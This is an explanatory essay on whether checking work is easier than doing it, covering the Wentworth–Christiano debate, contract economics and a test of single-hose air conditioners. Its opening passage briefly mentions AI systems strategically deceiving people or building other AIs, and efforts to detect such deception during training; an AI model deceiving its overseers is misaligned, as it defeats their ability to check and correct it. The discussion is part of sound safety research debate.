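Wentworth's 2024 essay attributes to Christiano the belief that checking is generally easy, and several readers thought this attribution was wrong. Christiano did not reply, so the people who defended him were giving their own understanding of his views. Another commenter said Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety since starting to work for the US government.

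One of them was a commenter whom others in the thread called Mark, probably Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. He thought that checking is typically easier than making, and that this matters for the risks from AI. He accused Wentworth of moving from the claim that "some" properties are hard to check to the claim that "all or most" are. Wentworth replied that a single hard-to-check property could be fatal in a powerful AI system, and he listed candidates, including whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations in the same way as ours.

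Mark replied that strategic deception is a large set of features, and that people can check some of them for evidence about whether a system is dangerous. A third participant guessed that Mark would give the strategy of selecting against detectable deception more than a 30% chance of working, and that Wentworth would give it less than 5%. But Mark also thought the chance was pretty low, because people understand so little about these systems. He put more weight on finding out how often a training process produces deceptive systems, and then changing or stopping it. The third participant concluded that Mark and Wentworth broadly agreed about the odds and disagreed more about whether anyone would stop, and took this as evidence against Wentworth's explanation of his differences with Christiano.

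The accusation of sliding from "some" to "most" is only partly fair. Wentworth claims that most goods are bad in some way that the buyer overlooks. A chair with thirty important properties the buyer can check and one the buyer can't would fit this claim, even though most of its important properties are checkable. But the claim isn't enough to support his tentative idea that the hidden property is the main bottleneck. Xu has objected to that idea separately, doubting that people can reliably predict the bottleneck of a complex and uncertain project by thinking about it. If the bottleneck could be in many places, work on any of them is useful, because success rules out one possible obstacle and failure is evidence that the bottleneck is there.

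Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected more simply that he and Christiano claim "verification is easier than generation", while Wentworth was arguing against "verification is easy". So Shah didn't much care about a refrigerator's non-obvious flaws. In the invoice example, Wentworth's evidence would show that the review takes 50 hours instead of five and still misses things. Shah is asking whether the company would have done better to spend 200 hours writing the program.

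Shah acknowledged that he and Christiano might be fooling themselves, and that their intuitions might really come from a belief that checking is easy. So he went through the cases where Wentworth thought this belief mattered. He said that their dispute about air conditioners had very little bearing on his views about AI. His view of bureaucracies relied mostly on the observation that large ones often do better than small organisations. He argued for handing safety research to AI on the grounds that each generation of systems could help align the next, and that there is no better option if people can't slow AI progress.

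His distinction answers the complaint about household goods, but it makes the view harder to test. Nobody in the thread measured how much work it takes to check a product and to make it to the same standard. People buy refrigerators instead of building them, which is good evidence that buying is worthwhile but little help in judging how much checking contributes. Buyers also rely on reputation, regulation and the fact that millions of other people already own the same model.

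### What the view concedes

Christiano accepts that checking is no easier than making in plenty of cases, though he was less sure how much those cases matter. Shah does not deny that large organisations have obvious and easily fixable problems, and claims only that they often outperform smaller ones anyway. Even if checking a job is easier than doing it, a particular client may not be able to delegate it, since they may lack the training that would make checking practical.

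Hiring is a difficult case for this view, and a commenter in the 2024 thread used it to show that Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy. The commenter said Christiano is good at hiring because he realises how hard it is to verify that someone is good at their job. An employer who can judge a finished program still has to predict, from an interview and a few samples, how the applicant will handle work nobody has thought of yet. The applicant chose the samples, and the employer will seldom learn how the rejected candidates would have done.

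## The view that the right contract can manage the gap

An employer who can't tell how good an applicant is can still decide how to pay whoever gets the job, which duties to combine in it, and who bears the cost when the work goes wrong. Economists who study contracts mostly approach hidden quality through these choices. They assume that clients often can't check everything they care about, and that specialists will neglect some of it as a result. Because the neglect follows from the specialist's incentives, a client can predict it and choose terms that limit it. These economists would agree with Wentworth that a firm has little reason to fix problems its buyers never notice, but they think the damage also depends on the terms of the deal.

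### Paying for one task out of two

Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the narrow skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model in which the opponents can be right, even if the exam is accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

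Earlier models had mostly treated a job as a single task. Their main argument against incentive pay was that it exposes workers to luck, since a good teacher may get a weak class. In the new model the specialist also has to divide effort between tasks. Suppose there are two, and the client can measure only the first:

- *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the specialist's efforts on the measured and unmeasured tasks.
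- *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is the value of the work to the client.
- *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is the personal cost of the effort to the specialist.
- *x* = *t*₁ + *ε* is the measurement, where *ε* is a random error with variance *σ*².
- *w* = *s* + *αx* is the specialist's pay, made up of a fixed salary *s* and a bonus at rate *α*.

The client and the specialist together gain *B* − *C* − ½*rα*²*σ*², where *r* measures the specialist's dislike of risk and the last term is the cost of an uncertain income. The salary only divides this gain between them, so the problem is to choose the bonus rate.

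The specialist works on the measured task until the bonus for doing a little more would only just make up for the extra effort. The unmeasured task earns nothing, so the specialist does only as much of it as they would do willingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume this amount is more than zero, because people enjoy work up to a point.

Write *B*₁ and *B*₂ for the value of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the specialist does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is the rate at which more of one task makes the other harder. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, and each extra unit of measured effort draws *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units away from the unmeasured task. The best bonus rate is then

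*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

The numerator is the client's gain on the measured task minus the client's loss on the other. The denominator grows with the measurement error and the specialist's dislike of risk, so an increase in either means a smaller bonus. If work on one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one.

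To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a teacher with no bonus spends 10 hours a week on basic skills, which the exam covers, and 10 on reasoning, which it doesn't. A bonus of $30 for each hour's worth of basic skills changes the split to 14 hours and 8. Each extra hour on basic skills therefore costs half an hour of reasoning. An hour of basic skills is worth $40 to the school, and the exam measures it perfectly, so the bottom line of the formula is 1. The best bonus is $40 minus half the value of an hour of reasoning:

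| Value to the school of an hour on reasoning | Best bonus per hour of basic skills |
|---|---|
| $0 | $40 |
| $20 | $30 |
| $80 | $0 |
| $100 | −$10 |

In the $80 case, a $30 bonus would gain the school four hours worth $40 each and lose it two hours worth $80 each, so the teacher would work two hours longer and the school would be no better off. In the last case, the school would do best to penalise good exam results slightly, if teachers had no easy way of lowering them on purpose.

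If an hour of work is equally tiring on either task, a specialist who earns even slightly more from one will drop the other completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation, where contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. If a builder who gave no attention to detail would leave the owner with a worthless job, the best contract of this form pays a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Commercial construction contracts often do reward finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify and monitor quality, and a bonus for speed is less likely to reduce it. They also mention a simpler possibility, that homeowners change the design too often for a deadline to hold.

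The case for a fixed wage depends heavily on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus. A specialist who did nothing without a bonus would also do nothing for a fixed wage. The specialist in this version doesn't care how the hours are divided, so the client can ask for a sensible split and get it. Studies of measured services have tried to determine whether real workers shift their effort as the model predicts.

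Clients can also change the job. For example, a school could have one teacher teach basic skills, with a bonus, and another teach reasoning for a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, if two workers will put in different amounts of effort, the client should give all the easily measured tasks to the one who does more and the rest to the other. But tasks often can't be split this way. For example, one worker can't be responsible for making a part quickly while another is responsible for making the same part carefully. Employers can also forbid competing activities, such as personal phone calls, instead of rewarding the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that some rigid rules in bureaucracies are a reasonable response to work that nobody can measure well.

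### Employees and contractors

Another choice is whether to use an employee or an outside firm. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modelled this choice for public services such as prisons. They assumed that some aspects of quality are *non-contractible*, meaning that the government can see them but couldn't prove them to a court, so no contract can enforce them.

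Whoever runs the service can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but does damage *b*(*e*) to non-contractible quality. Effort on quality brings an improvement worth *q*(*i*) after its costs. A contractor who controls the prison can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving. To profit from an improvement, though, the contractor has to persuade the government to pay extra, and the model assumes they split the gain equally. A public employee needs approval for both kinds of change and gets at most half of the net gain, and usually less, because the government could keep part of the idea and replace the employee. Let *λ* be the share of the gain that depends on keeping that employee.

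Each party continues until one more dollar's worth of effort brings in one more dollar. With *c*′, *b*′ and *q*′ as the effects of a little more effort, this gives:

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c*′ − *b*′ = 1 | *q*′ = 1 |
| Contractor | *c*′ = 1 | ½*q*′ = 1 |
| Public employee | (*λ*/2)(*c*′ − *b*′) = 1 | (*λ*/2)*q*′ = 1 |

The damage *b*′ is missing from the contractor's row, so the contractor cuts costs too much. The employee does too little of everything.

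Suppose that replacing experienced guards with cheaper ones would save a prison $100,000, do $90,000 of harm, and take $30,000 worth of the manager's effort to arrange. A contractor would do it and gain $70,000, but society would lose $20,000. If *λ* is one half, a public manager would get only a quarter of the $10,000 net gain, too little to justify the effort. Now suppose the manager could also devise a new training scheme worth $100,000, again with $30,000 of effort. The contractor would devise it because they would get $50,000, but the public manager would get only $25,000, which is less than the effort is worth. After the effort, the scheme is worth $70,000 to society, more than the $20,000 lost by replacing the guards, so the government should use the contractor. If no such scheme is possible, it should run the prison itself.

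Hart and colleagues find that contracting out is better when cutting costs does little damage, or when there are few costs to cut and in-house employees have little incentive to improve quality. In-house provision is better when the damage almost cancels the savings and either quality improvements matter little or employees have about as much reason as contractors to make them. In the model, contractors always cost less, but their quality may be better or worse. The model leaves out cuts that do more harm than they save, and including them would strengthen the case for keeping a service in-house.

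Rubbish collection is an easy case for contracting out, since a badly trained crew does little harm. Weapons are another, because a buyer can write performance requirements into the contract and innovation matters a great deal. Prisons are harder. In the mid-1990s private firms held about 3% of American prisoners, for perhaps 10% less per prisoner than public prisons, mainly because they paid guards less. The contracts were long and detailed, and could require a prison to meet the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons. But most of these standards required a prison to have a written policy on some subject without saying what the policy should be. The standard on force allowed it only as a last resort for a few purposes, such as self-defence and preventing escapes, which left a great deal to the guards' judgement. Few requirements covered the quality of staff.

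Hart and colleagues admit that the evidence on what happened next is thin. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico favoured the private one. But in a Tennessee comparison covering fifteen months, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at two public prisons. In its report, the state still rated all three highly and thought the prisons might have recorded injuries differently. This illustrates why a government couldn't easily solve the problem by fining prisons for injuries, since the staff who would report them work for the firm that would pay the fine.

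The contractor ESMOR won the contract to run an immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified what kind of guards to hire, but its wording let ESMOR hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract's rules on training, and the government had failed to enforce them, so only part of this failure came from quality that a contract couldn't specify.

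Hart and colleagues conclude that the case against private prisons is plausible, and strongest for maximum-security prisons, where guards control violence by threatening force. At the time, only 4 of 88 private prisons in the United States were maximum-security.

Levin and Tadelis (2010), in *Contracting for Government Services*, studied a wide range of services in American cities and found that cities were less likely to contract out those for which a performance contract was harder to write and administer, though local politics also affected the decision. Private firms seem to behave similarly. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on makers of electronic components, some of whom employed their own sales staff in one district and used independent agents in another. The best predictor of the choice was how hard managers thought it was to measure each salesperson's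 sales. These patterns fit both models and suggest that clients often recognise the problem. They don't show that residents or firms got better work as a result, and a city may have other reasons to keep a hard-to-measure service in-house, such as a strong union.

### Liability, verifiability and the price list

Competition can partly replace a contract if customers can judge what they get. Hart and colleagues think it would work well for schools, because a school that cut corners would lose students. They expect it to work less well for hospitals, since patients often can't tell when a hospital has withheld care to save money. Repairs and medical treatment raise the further problem that the seller also tells the buyer what to buy.

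Dulleck and Kerschbamer give conditions under which competition prevents fraud even there. A customer has either a minor or a major fault and doesn't know which. The major treatment fixes both faults, but the minor one fixes only the minor fault. Two of their conditions concern what a seller can get away with:

- **Liability** means that a seller can't give the minor treatment to someone who needs the major one. A law or an enforceable warranty might ensure this.
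- **Verifiability** means that a seller can't charge for the major treatment after providing the minor one. The customer can confirm what the seller did, for example by asking for the old parts, but may still have no idea whether it was necessary.

If customers are alike and each has to accept treatment from the seller who diagnosed them, either condition is enough for honest and efficient service.

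When customers can verify which repair was done, the right prices can keep a garage honest. Suppose a minor repair costs the garage $100 and a major one $500. If it charges $150 and $550, it makes $50 either way and has no reason to lie about the fault. If it charges $150 and $700, it makes more on major repairs, so it will recommend one to everybody. Customers who know the costs can see this and will avoid that garage, so garages do best by charging the same margin on both. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that the uniform hourly rates of many repair shops may be an example.

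With liability alone, the customer can't tell which repair the garage did, so if the prices differed, the garage would always bill for the more expensive one. The solution is to charge one price for both repairs. If a quarter of customers have the major fault, the average repair costs $200, and competing garages will charge everyone that amount. A garage that does a needless major repair then wastes $400 of its own money, and liability stops it from doing too little. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this to health plans that provide all of a member's care for a fixed fee. One of their referees thought this view of health plans might be naive, presumably because such a plan saves money whenever it can get away with treating people less.

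If neither condition holds, sellers always provide the minor treatment and charge for the major one. Customers expect this and stop buying unless a successful repair is worth a great deal to them. The other conditions matter too. If a second opinion is cheap, a rival can offer only minor repairs for $150 and take the customers who need nothing more away from the garage that charges $200. That garage then has to charge more for the major repairs that remain, and some customers pay for two diagnoses. If customers differ in how likely they are to need the major repair, a garage without competitors may diagnose some of them honestly and sell the rest a major repair without a diagnosis.

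Dulleck and Kerschbamer call it a very strong assumption that customers know what each treatment costs the seller. In their model, customers also notice undertreatment. Dulleck et al., who report an experiment on these markets in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that other economists also count products like tuna caught without harming dolphins as credence goods. Liability is much less useful for those products, because the customer notices no failure to complain about.

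### What reputation can protect

Many clients have no enforceable contract, or would spend more on going to court than they spent on the product. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how far the threat of losing customers can replace the law. To isolate this threat, they assumed that managers care only about money and that no court will enforce a promise of quality. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, all the others find out by the next time they buy.

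Even then, ordinary competition isn't enough to ensure good quality. If competition drives the price of a good product down to the cost of making it, a firm earns no future profit by staying honest, so it loses nothing by cheating today. It will make the cheapest product that buyers can't tell apart from the good one. To get good quality, buyers have to pay more than the cost of production, so that the firm has future profits to lose.

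If *H* is the honest firm's extra profit in each period, *D* is the profit from a single period of cheating, and *r* is now the interest rate per period, honesty pays when

*D*/*H* < (1 + *r*)/*r*.

At 5% interest a year, a firm whose customers buy again every year will stay honest as long as one year of cheating earns less than 21 times the extra profit from an honest year. But Klein and Leffler define a period as the time until customers buy again. For a chair that people replace after ten years, the interest over a period is about 63%, and the limit falls to about 2.6 times the extra profit from an honest period. During those ten years, the maker of bad chairs can sell to everyone who hasn't yet found out. Buyers must therefore pay a higher price to keep a firm honest when bad quality takes longer to discover.

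High profits would normally attract competitors who undercut the price. In this model they can't, because buyers take a lower price to mean bad quality. Firms compete instead by spending money they couldn't recover if they lost their customers, for example on an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. These assets work like a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Klein and Leffler think advertising can work the same way, because even an advertisement with no useful facts about the product shows buyers that the firm has spent money only future sales will repay.

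Their assumption that bad news reaches everyone is generous, and they note that slower communication would raise the necessary price. The arrangement fails if buyers know when a firm will close, because the firm then has no reason to be honest in the last period. Buyers therefore won't pay extra in that period, which leaves the firm with no future premium to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain final date doesn't have this effect.

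Reputation also protects buyers only from defects they eventually discover. The driver who bought needless brake shoes will never warn anyone about the garage. A higher price can make up for a small chance of discovery, but no price is high enough if the chance is zero. An expensive shop front shows that the firm has a lot to lose if customers are disappointed, but it is no evidence about defects they will never discover.

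### When the client does not know what is hidden

Clients in these models can manage without inspecting everything, but they know a lot. Holmstrom and Milgrom's client knows what the unmeasured task is and how much it is worth. In Hart and colleagues' model, the government can see the damage from cheaper guards but can't prove it in court. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's customers know there are two possible faults, how common each is and what the repairs cost. Klein and Leffler's buyers know what a good product costs to make.

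Wentworth complains that clients often don't have this knowledge. At first he could have told a lawyer or a furniture maker about his sore neck, but not about the angle that caused it. Buyers can't ask for a separate bonus, or compare prices, for a property they have never thought of.

The multitask model can still help such a client. Suppose the school doesn't know what its teachers do in the hours the exam doesn't cover, but thinks those hours are equally likely to be worth $80 each or nothing. Their expected value is $40, so the best bonus for basic skills is $20, half of what it would be if the school ignored the other hours. A client who only suspects that the measurements miss something important therefore has a reason to offer a smaller bonus for good measured results. But the client still has to guess how much the missing part is worth and how much of it the bonus would displace.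 A smaller bonus also only reduces the temptation to neglect that part. With a fixed wage, the specialist has to know what else matters and be willing to do it, because the client can't ask for it.

In-house provision also helps less than it first seems to. In the earlier prison example, cheaper guards save $100,000 and do $90,000 of harm. If the government were unaware of the harm, it would approve the change. With *λ* at one half, the change still wouldn't happen, because the public manager would get $25,000 for $30,000 worth of effort. The prisoners would be safer than under a contractor, but only because the manager had too little to gain. If the cheaper guards took $20,000 worth of effort to arrange, the public manager would hire them too.

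Liability requires the least foresight from the client, who has to notice the harm and show what caused it but doesn't have to predict it. If furniture makers had to pay for every sore neck their chairs caused, they would have a reason to study sitting angles even if none of their customers had heard of the subject. Wentworth noticed his sore neck, but proving that the chair caused it would have been difficult, because the desk and the screen also contributed and the chair's maker controlled neither.

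Contracts also work much better against dishonest specialists than against mistaken ones. Louis XV could have required anyone selling him protection against smallpox to leave a large deposit, which they would lose if he caught the disease. This would have deterred sellers who knew that their remedies were useless, but not a faith healer who believed in his cure. It might also have deterred Jesty, a farmer who may not have had the money.

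## A test case: the single-hose air conditioner

In 2022 Wentworth and Christiano argued about whether a portable air conditioner had a serious hidden defect, and Wentworth tried to settle the question by taking measurements. He had sorted Amazon's air conditioners by customer rating, and the first new machine of the kind he wanted had 4.7 stars out of 5. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* he argued that it had a major design fault that its buyers had missed.

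A single-hose portable air conditioner stands inside the room, takes in room air and splits it into two streams. It pumps heat from one stream to the other, then blows the cold stream back into the room and the hot stream out of the window through a hose. Warm outdoor air leaks in through gaps around the house to replace the air that leaves. Engineers call this leakage *infiltration*. A two-hose machine draws in outdoor air through a second hose, heats it and blows it out again without mixing it with the air in the room.

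Only 4 of the 104 reviews gave the machine one star, and Wentworth found none that mentioned hot air coming in. He thought people felt the cold air in front of the machine and concluded that it was working. When several readers took him to mean that it didn't cool the room at all, he explained that it did, but was "stupidly inefficient". He believed buyers would happily have paid a little more for a second hose if they had understood the problem. He had made the same mistake himself in 2019, when he bought a single-hose machine for a heat wave. He searched the box for a second hose because he didn't know that such machines existed.

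The "takeoff" in Wentworth's title is the period when AI improves very rapidly. Some people hope a slow takeoff would let developers find and fix faults as they appear. He used the air conditioner to argue that extra time doesn't help with faults that nobody notices. Christiano agreed that people could fail to fix problems with AI even with a long time to do it, but he doubted that the air conditioner was a good example.

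### How much cooling does one hose lose?

Christiano compared the heat that leaves the room with the heat that comes back. Each cubic foot of air that the machine blows out carries away heat in proportion to the difference between the exhaust temperature and the room temperature. Each cubic foot that leaks in brings back heat in proportion to the difference between the outdoor temperature and the room temperature. If the two volumes are equal, the share of the cooling lost is

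(outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside).

He had seen people online report exhaust temperatures of 130°F. With exhaust that hot, keeping a room at 70°F on an 85°F day wastes (85 − 70)/(130 − 70), or a quarter, of the cooling. On a 100°F day it wastes half. He expected a typical loss of 25–30%. A machine that loses 25% delivers 75% of the cooling it could, so a second hose would improve it by 33% (100/75). For a loss of 30%, the improvement is 43% (100/70). He therefore forecast that a second hose would improve cooling by 33–43%.

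Wentworth expected a second hose to double the cooling. In his model, both machines supply cold air at a fixed temperature, but the one-hose machine also draws an equal amount of outdoor air into the room. If the cold air is at 60°F and the outdoor air is at 90°F, the one-hose machine brings the room to 75°F, halfway between the two, and the two-hose machine brings it to 60°F. He thought the fixed temperature was the weakest assumption, since a machine presumably blows colder air when it takes in colder air.

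Two published sources seemed to support Christiano. One was the product-review site Wirecutter, which had tried the same machine with one hose and with two and found little difference. Wentworth guessed that the reviewers had tested it in cool weather, but they described testing their finalists during a sweltering week in Boston, and he admitted that he was almost convinced. He then learned that they had placed their sensors only 3 and 6 feet from the machine, while he expected the problem to be worst on the far side of the room. Christiano thought sensors anywhere in the room would still pick up much of the effect.

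The other source was the US Department of Energy's efficiency rating, which takes infiltration into account. But 80% of the rating comes from a test at 83°F outdoors and 80°F indoors, where infiltration hardly matters. The other 20% comes from a test at 95°F outdoors, so the weighted average difference between outdoors and indoors is only 5.4°F. Under this rating, one-hose machines score about 15% lower than similar two-hose machines. Christiano agreed that the rating was too generous and thought a 10°F difference was more realistic, which brought him back to a loss of 25–30%. By his figures, the rating understated the loss by almost half. Some manufacturers evidently knew about the problem. Wentworth read their comments on the proposed rating and found that they had resisted counting infiltration and warned that one-hose machines might not survive in the market if the rating counted it fully.

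### The test

Wentworth published his plan and forecast in *Preregistration* before running the test, so that he couldn't quietly change them to suit the results. He would attach a cardboard second hose to the air conditioner he had bought in 2019, which already had two air intakes and two fans. He would run it in a bedroom of about 250 square feet, on a day of at least 80°F, until the temperature stopped changing, and then measure how much cooler the room was than the air outside. He chose to measure temperature rather than electricity use because he cared more about comfort than the bill, and he had no power meter available.

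He was 90% confident that this difference would be at least 50% larger with two hoses than with one, and his median guess was that it would double.

Wentworth reported the results in June, in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*. He had hung thermometers in the corners of the room, in the middle of each wall and from the ceiling, and put others at the window openings and on the balcony. It was 85–88°F outside for most of the day. With the fan on low, the room was 20.6°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two, a 10% improvement. With the fan on high, the differences were 18.7°F and 22.2°F, a 19% improvement. Both men had predicted a much larger improvement, and Wentworth opened his report by saying that his main prediction was wrong.

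He had also measured the room with the machine off, as a control, and it was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors. Most of the difference he had planned to credit to the machine had some other cause, such as cool air in neighbouring rooms or walls that warmed up slowly. So he compared the runs with the control instead. The room was 68.9°F with the machine off, 66.3°F with one hose and 63.8°F with two (both with the fan on high). By this measure the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, close to the doubling he had expected.

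The exhaust readings supported the same conclusion. The exhaust was 98–100°F with one hose, far below the 130°F Christiano had assumed. With the exhaust at 99°F, the room at 66.3°F and the outside air at 85°F, Christiano's formula gives a loss of 57%, so a second hose would more than double the cooling.

### What the reanalysis is worth

Wentworth had a good reason to change the baseline, because the planned measure mostly captured something other than the machine. But he chose the new analysis after the old one contradicted his forecast, and the new one gave almost exactly the answer he had predicted. The 100% result would have been strong evidence for his forecast if he had preregistered that analysis, but it is much weaker evidence now, since he might have looked less hard for problems if the first result had pleased him. He told readers to be suspicious of the result for this reason,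 and admitted a slight concern that he was avoiding evidence against his view.

A commenter found a problem with the new baseline too. Wentworth ran the control in the evening, when it was 82°F outside, a few degrees cooler than during the other runs. This made the room cooler with the machine off, which reduced both cooling figures and exaggerated the ratio between them. The commenter's correction was to take the 13.1°F away from each of the original differences. With the fan on high, the three methods give:

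| Method | One hose | Two hoses | Gain from second hose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered: degrees below outdoors | 18.7 | 22.2 | 19% |
| Corrected: degrees below outdoors, minus 13.1 | 5.6 | 9.1 | about 60% |
| Wentworth's: degrees below the room with the machine off | 2.6 | 5.1 | about 100% |

With the fan on low, the corrected gain is only about 30%. Another reader used a simple model of how fast the room warms up and found that the second hose nearly doubled the cooling, but that result relied on room-temperature changes of less than one degree. A commenter who had done energy-efficiency research said that a building takes about a day to respond to a change in temperature, so each run should have lasted longer than that. Wentworth's runs lasted about an hour. They are reasonable evidence that the second hose helped, but not enough to tell whether it improved cooling by 30% or 100%.

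Christiano eventually relied on calculation. For cooling from 85°F to 70°F, lowering the exhaust temperature from 130°F to 100°F raises the loss from 25% to 50%. But houses leak air in both directions, and when a machine blows air out, less air leaks out elsewhere, so extra outdoor air replaces only about half of the exhaust. This brings the loss back to 25%. The outdoor air is also humid, and condensing the water uses some of the machine's capacity, which raises the loss by about half. Christiano's final estimate was a 40% loss, equivalent to a gain of about 67% from a second hose. This is well above his own forecast and Wentworth's 50% threshold, but short of a doubling.

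A commenter who had studied clothes dryers as an energy consultant supplied the corrections for leaks and humidity. Christiano had missed the point about leaks but accepted it after thinking it through, and he related this to his view that checking is easier than making. He was amused that the one person in the discussion who knew the subject had received a single upvote. Most readers apparently did not recognise the expert, as Wentworth would expect.

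### Would informed buyers want a second hose?

Wentworth's case also depends on the price of avoiding the lost cooling, because even a large loss doesn't prove that buyers chose badly. A similar hose cost about $20 on Amazon, and the machine cost $300–500. He thought the second hose would obviously be worth buying unless it improved the cooling by well under 30%.

An engineer who had worked on other consumer products objected that making a two-hose machine adds more cost than the price of the hose. A larger box may fall into a more expensive shipping class, and a machine designed for one hose may compare badly with others designed for two. Wentworth replied that a maker could ship the hose separately, and that even a cost of $40 would be small beside the gain. This reply is strong for his own machine, which already had a second intake and fan. A machine with only one of each would need much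 larger changes.

The engineer also pointed out that insulating the hose would improve cooling cheaply, yet manufacturers don't include insulation. The engineer took this as a sign that they had good commercial reasons for leaving things out. Wentworth thought they left it out because buyers wouldn't notice the benefit. The missing insulation fits both explanations, so more examples like it would not help decide between them.

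The engineer argued that the one-hose machine had still done its job, because it cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is colder than many people want. But the room was already at 69°F with the machine off, so the test is weak evidence of how the machine would perform in a room that needs much more cooling, where Christiano's formula predicts a greater loss.

The most direct evidence against Wentworth came from a buyer who knew about two-hose machines and the physics behind them but bought a one-hose machine anyway. It was much cheaper, so the buyer didn't have to save for as long during the hot weather. The buyer also expected to move it every day and preferred to connect only one hose. A second hose can mean another fan, more noise and another opening in the window. This example shows that someone can understand the defect and still reasonably accept it, though one buyer can't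 tell us what most would choose.

Two-hose machines were also on sale. A Dutch reader counted the models at a large online shop, found that 3 out of 694 had two hoses, and thought this showed that the market had adapted to a country where people need air conditioning only a few days a year. An energy-efficiency specialist replied that those buyers still care how much cooling they get for their money. If a second hose adds 15% to the price and 25% to the cooling, they would do better to buy a smaller two-hose machine. The count doesn't settle who is right, because shops would stock few two-hose machines whether buyers had rejected them or had never thought about the difference. Another commenter noted that Amazon is also a poor place to judge how much buyers care about efficiency, because people usually buy the most efficient systems through professional installers.

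By 2022, the market showed some signs of shifting toward two-hose machines. Wirecutter had recently replaced its one-hose top pick with a two-hose machine that runs one hose inside the other, which makes it almost as easy to set up. It cost about three times as much as the machine Wentworth had criticised, and the site's budget pick still had one hose. Christiano suggested that better ratings and public discussion might be slowly correcting an old mistake. This counts somewhat against Wentworth's claim that waiting doesn't help, although the reviewers still wrote that a second hose usually made little difference.

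### What one product can show

Wentworth acknowledged before the test that he had cherry-picked the example. Confirming the defect would therefore be weak evidence for his claim that most goods have faults like this, while failing to confirm it would count more heavily against him. Afterwards he argued that such defects can't be very rare, or he wouldn't have found one. That follows only if he had considered few products. If 5% of products had a serious defect of this kind, someone who examined a hundred and could recognise the defect would find at least one more than 99% of the time. They would also find one if 60% were defective, so a single example hardly distinguishes the two possibilities.

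A random sample would easily distinguish a 5% defect rate from a 60% one. Among twenty products, a researcher should find about one defective product at the lower rate and about twelve at the higher. Commenters on the preregistration suggested two versions of this test. One was to take a representative sample of potential problems and see whether the market solves them. The other was to select many top-rated goods and services and look hard for harmful side effects that buyers had not taken into account. Wentworth's later proposal in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, to research random objects from his house, is similar, though one household's possessions are a narrow sample.

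The air conditioner case shows that researchers running such a study would first need to define a defect as something that buyers overlook, that harms them and that they would pay to fix. For each product, they would also need a specialist to look for faults, a realistic price for the repaired version and a trial run of any measurements. They could then explain the fault to ordinary buyers and offer them both versions at their real prices. If most still chose the original, as the informed buyer of the one-hose machine did, the fault would not count. The specialists should not know which answer anyone hopes for. One reader offered at least $1,000 for a careful comparison of air conditioners and wanted the tester to be someone who had never heard of the debate.

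Random checks for a single known hazard are much cheaper. *Platform Blues* (2019), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, quotes a press report that in 2013 Amazon employees scanned randomly selected products from outside sellers for lead, and about 10% failed. The figure comes from unnamed people familiar with the tests, and Amazon declined to comment. If it is right, it gives the rate of one defect that shoppers could not see, but not of the many others that nobody scanned for. A broader study would also miss some faults, because its specialists could count only those they knew how to recognise.

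## Do makers neglect what is not checked?

Nobody seems to have surveyed random products to find out how common hidden defects are. Researchers have more often studied the narrower question of what happens to the rest of a job when someone starts to measure and reward one part of it. The three views lead to different predictions. Wentworth expects neglect wherever buyers don't notice the difference. The multitask model predicts neglect when the measured and unmeasured tasks compete for the specialist's effort. On Christiano's side, the commenter who wrote about computer chips expected that a maker who tries hard to impress buyers will usually make a good product anyway.

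To compare these predictions, researchers need to see something that the client doesn't. They have used secret inspectors, a second exam, medical records and experienced programmers who read the code. The properties they studied had gone unchecked, but someone could have checked them with more effort. Researchers can't study a property this way if nobody knows how to test it.

### Factory workers and secret inspectors

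*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in Chinese factories where managers could see how much workers produced but not the quality of their work. The researchers introduced a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to record quality without the workers' knowledge.

The workers gave up some quality to produce more, but the size of the effect depended on whether their basic pay was a flat wage or a piece rate (a fixed amount per item). In a 2013 version of the paper, Hong and colleagues reported a large rise in quantity and a sharp fall in quality among flat-wage workers. Among piece-rate workers, quantity rose only slightly and quality did not change. The published version describes the trade-off as statistically significant only for the flat-wage workers, so the others may still have had a smaller loss of quality.

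The bonus may have had little effect on the second group's quality because that quality was already poor. Suppose a worker can make 100 items a day carefully, with 2 defects, or 130 in a hurry, with 8. A worker on a flat wage has no reason to hurry until the bonus arrives. A worker on a piece rate may have been hurrying for years, so a further bonus changes little. The experiment measured how quality responded to the bonus, so a small response doesn't show that quality was good. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they did.

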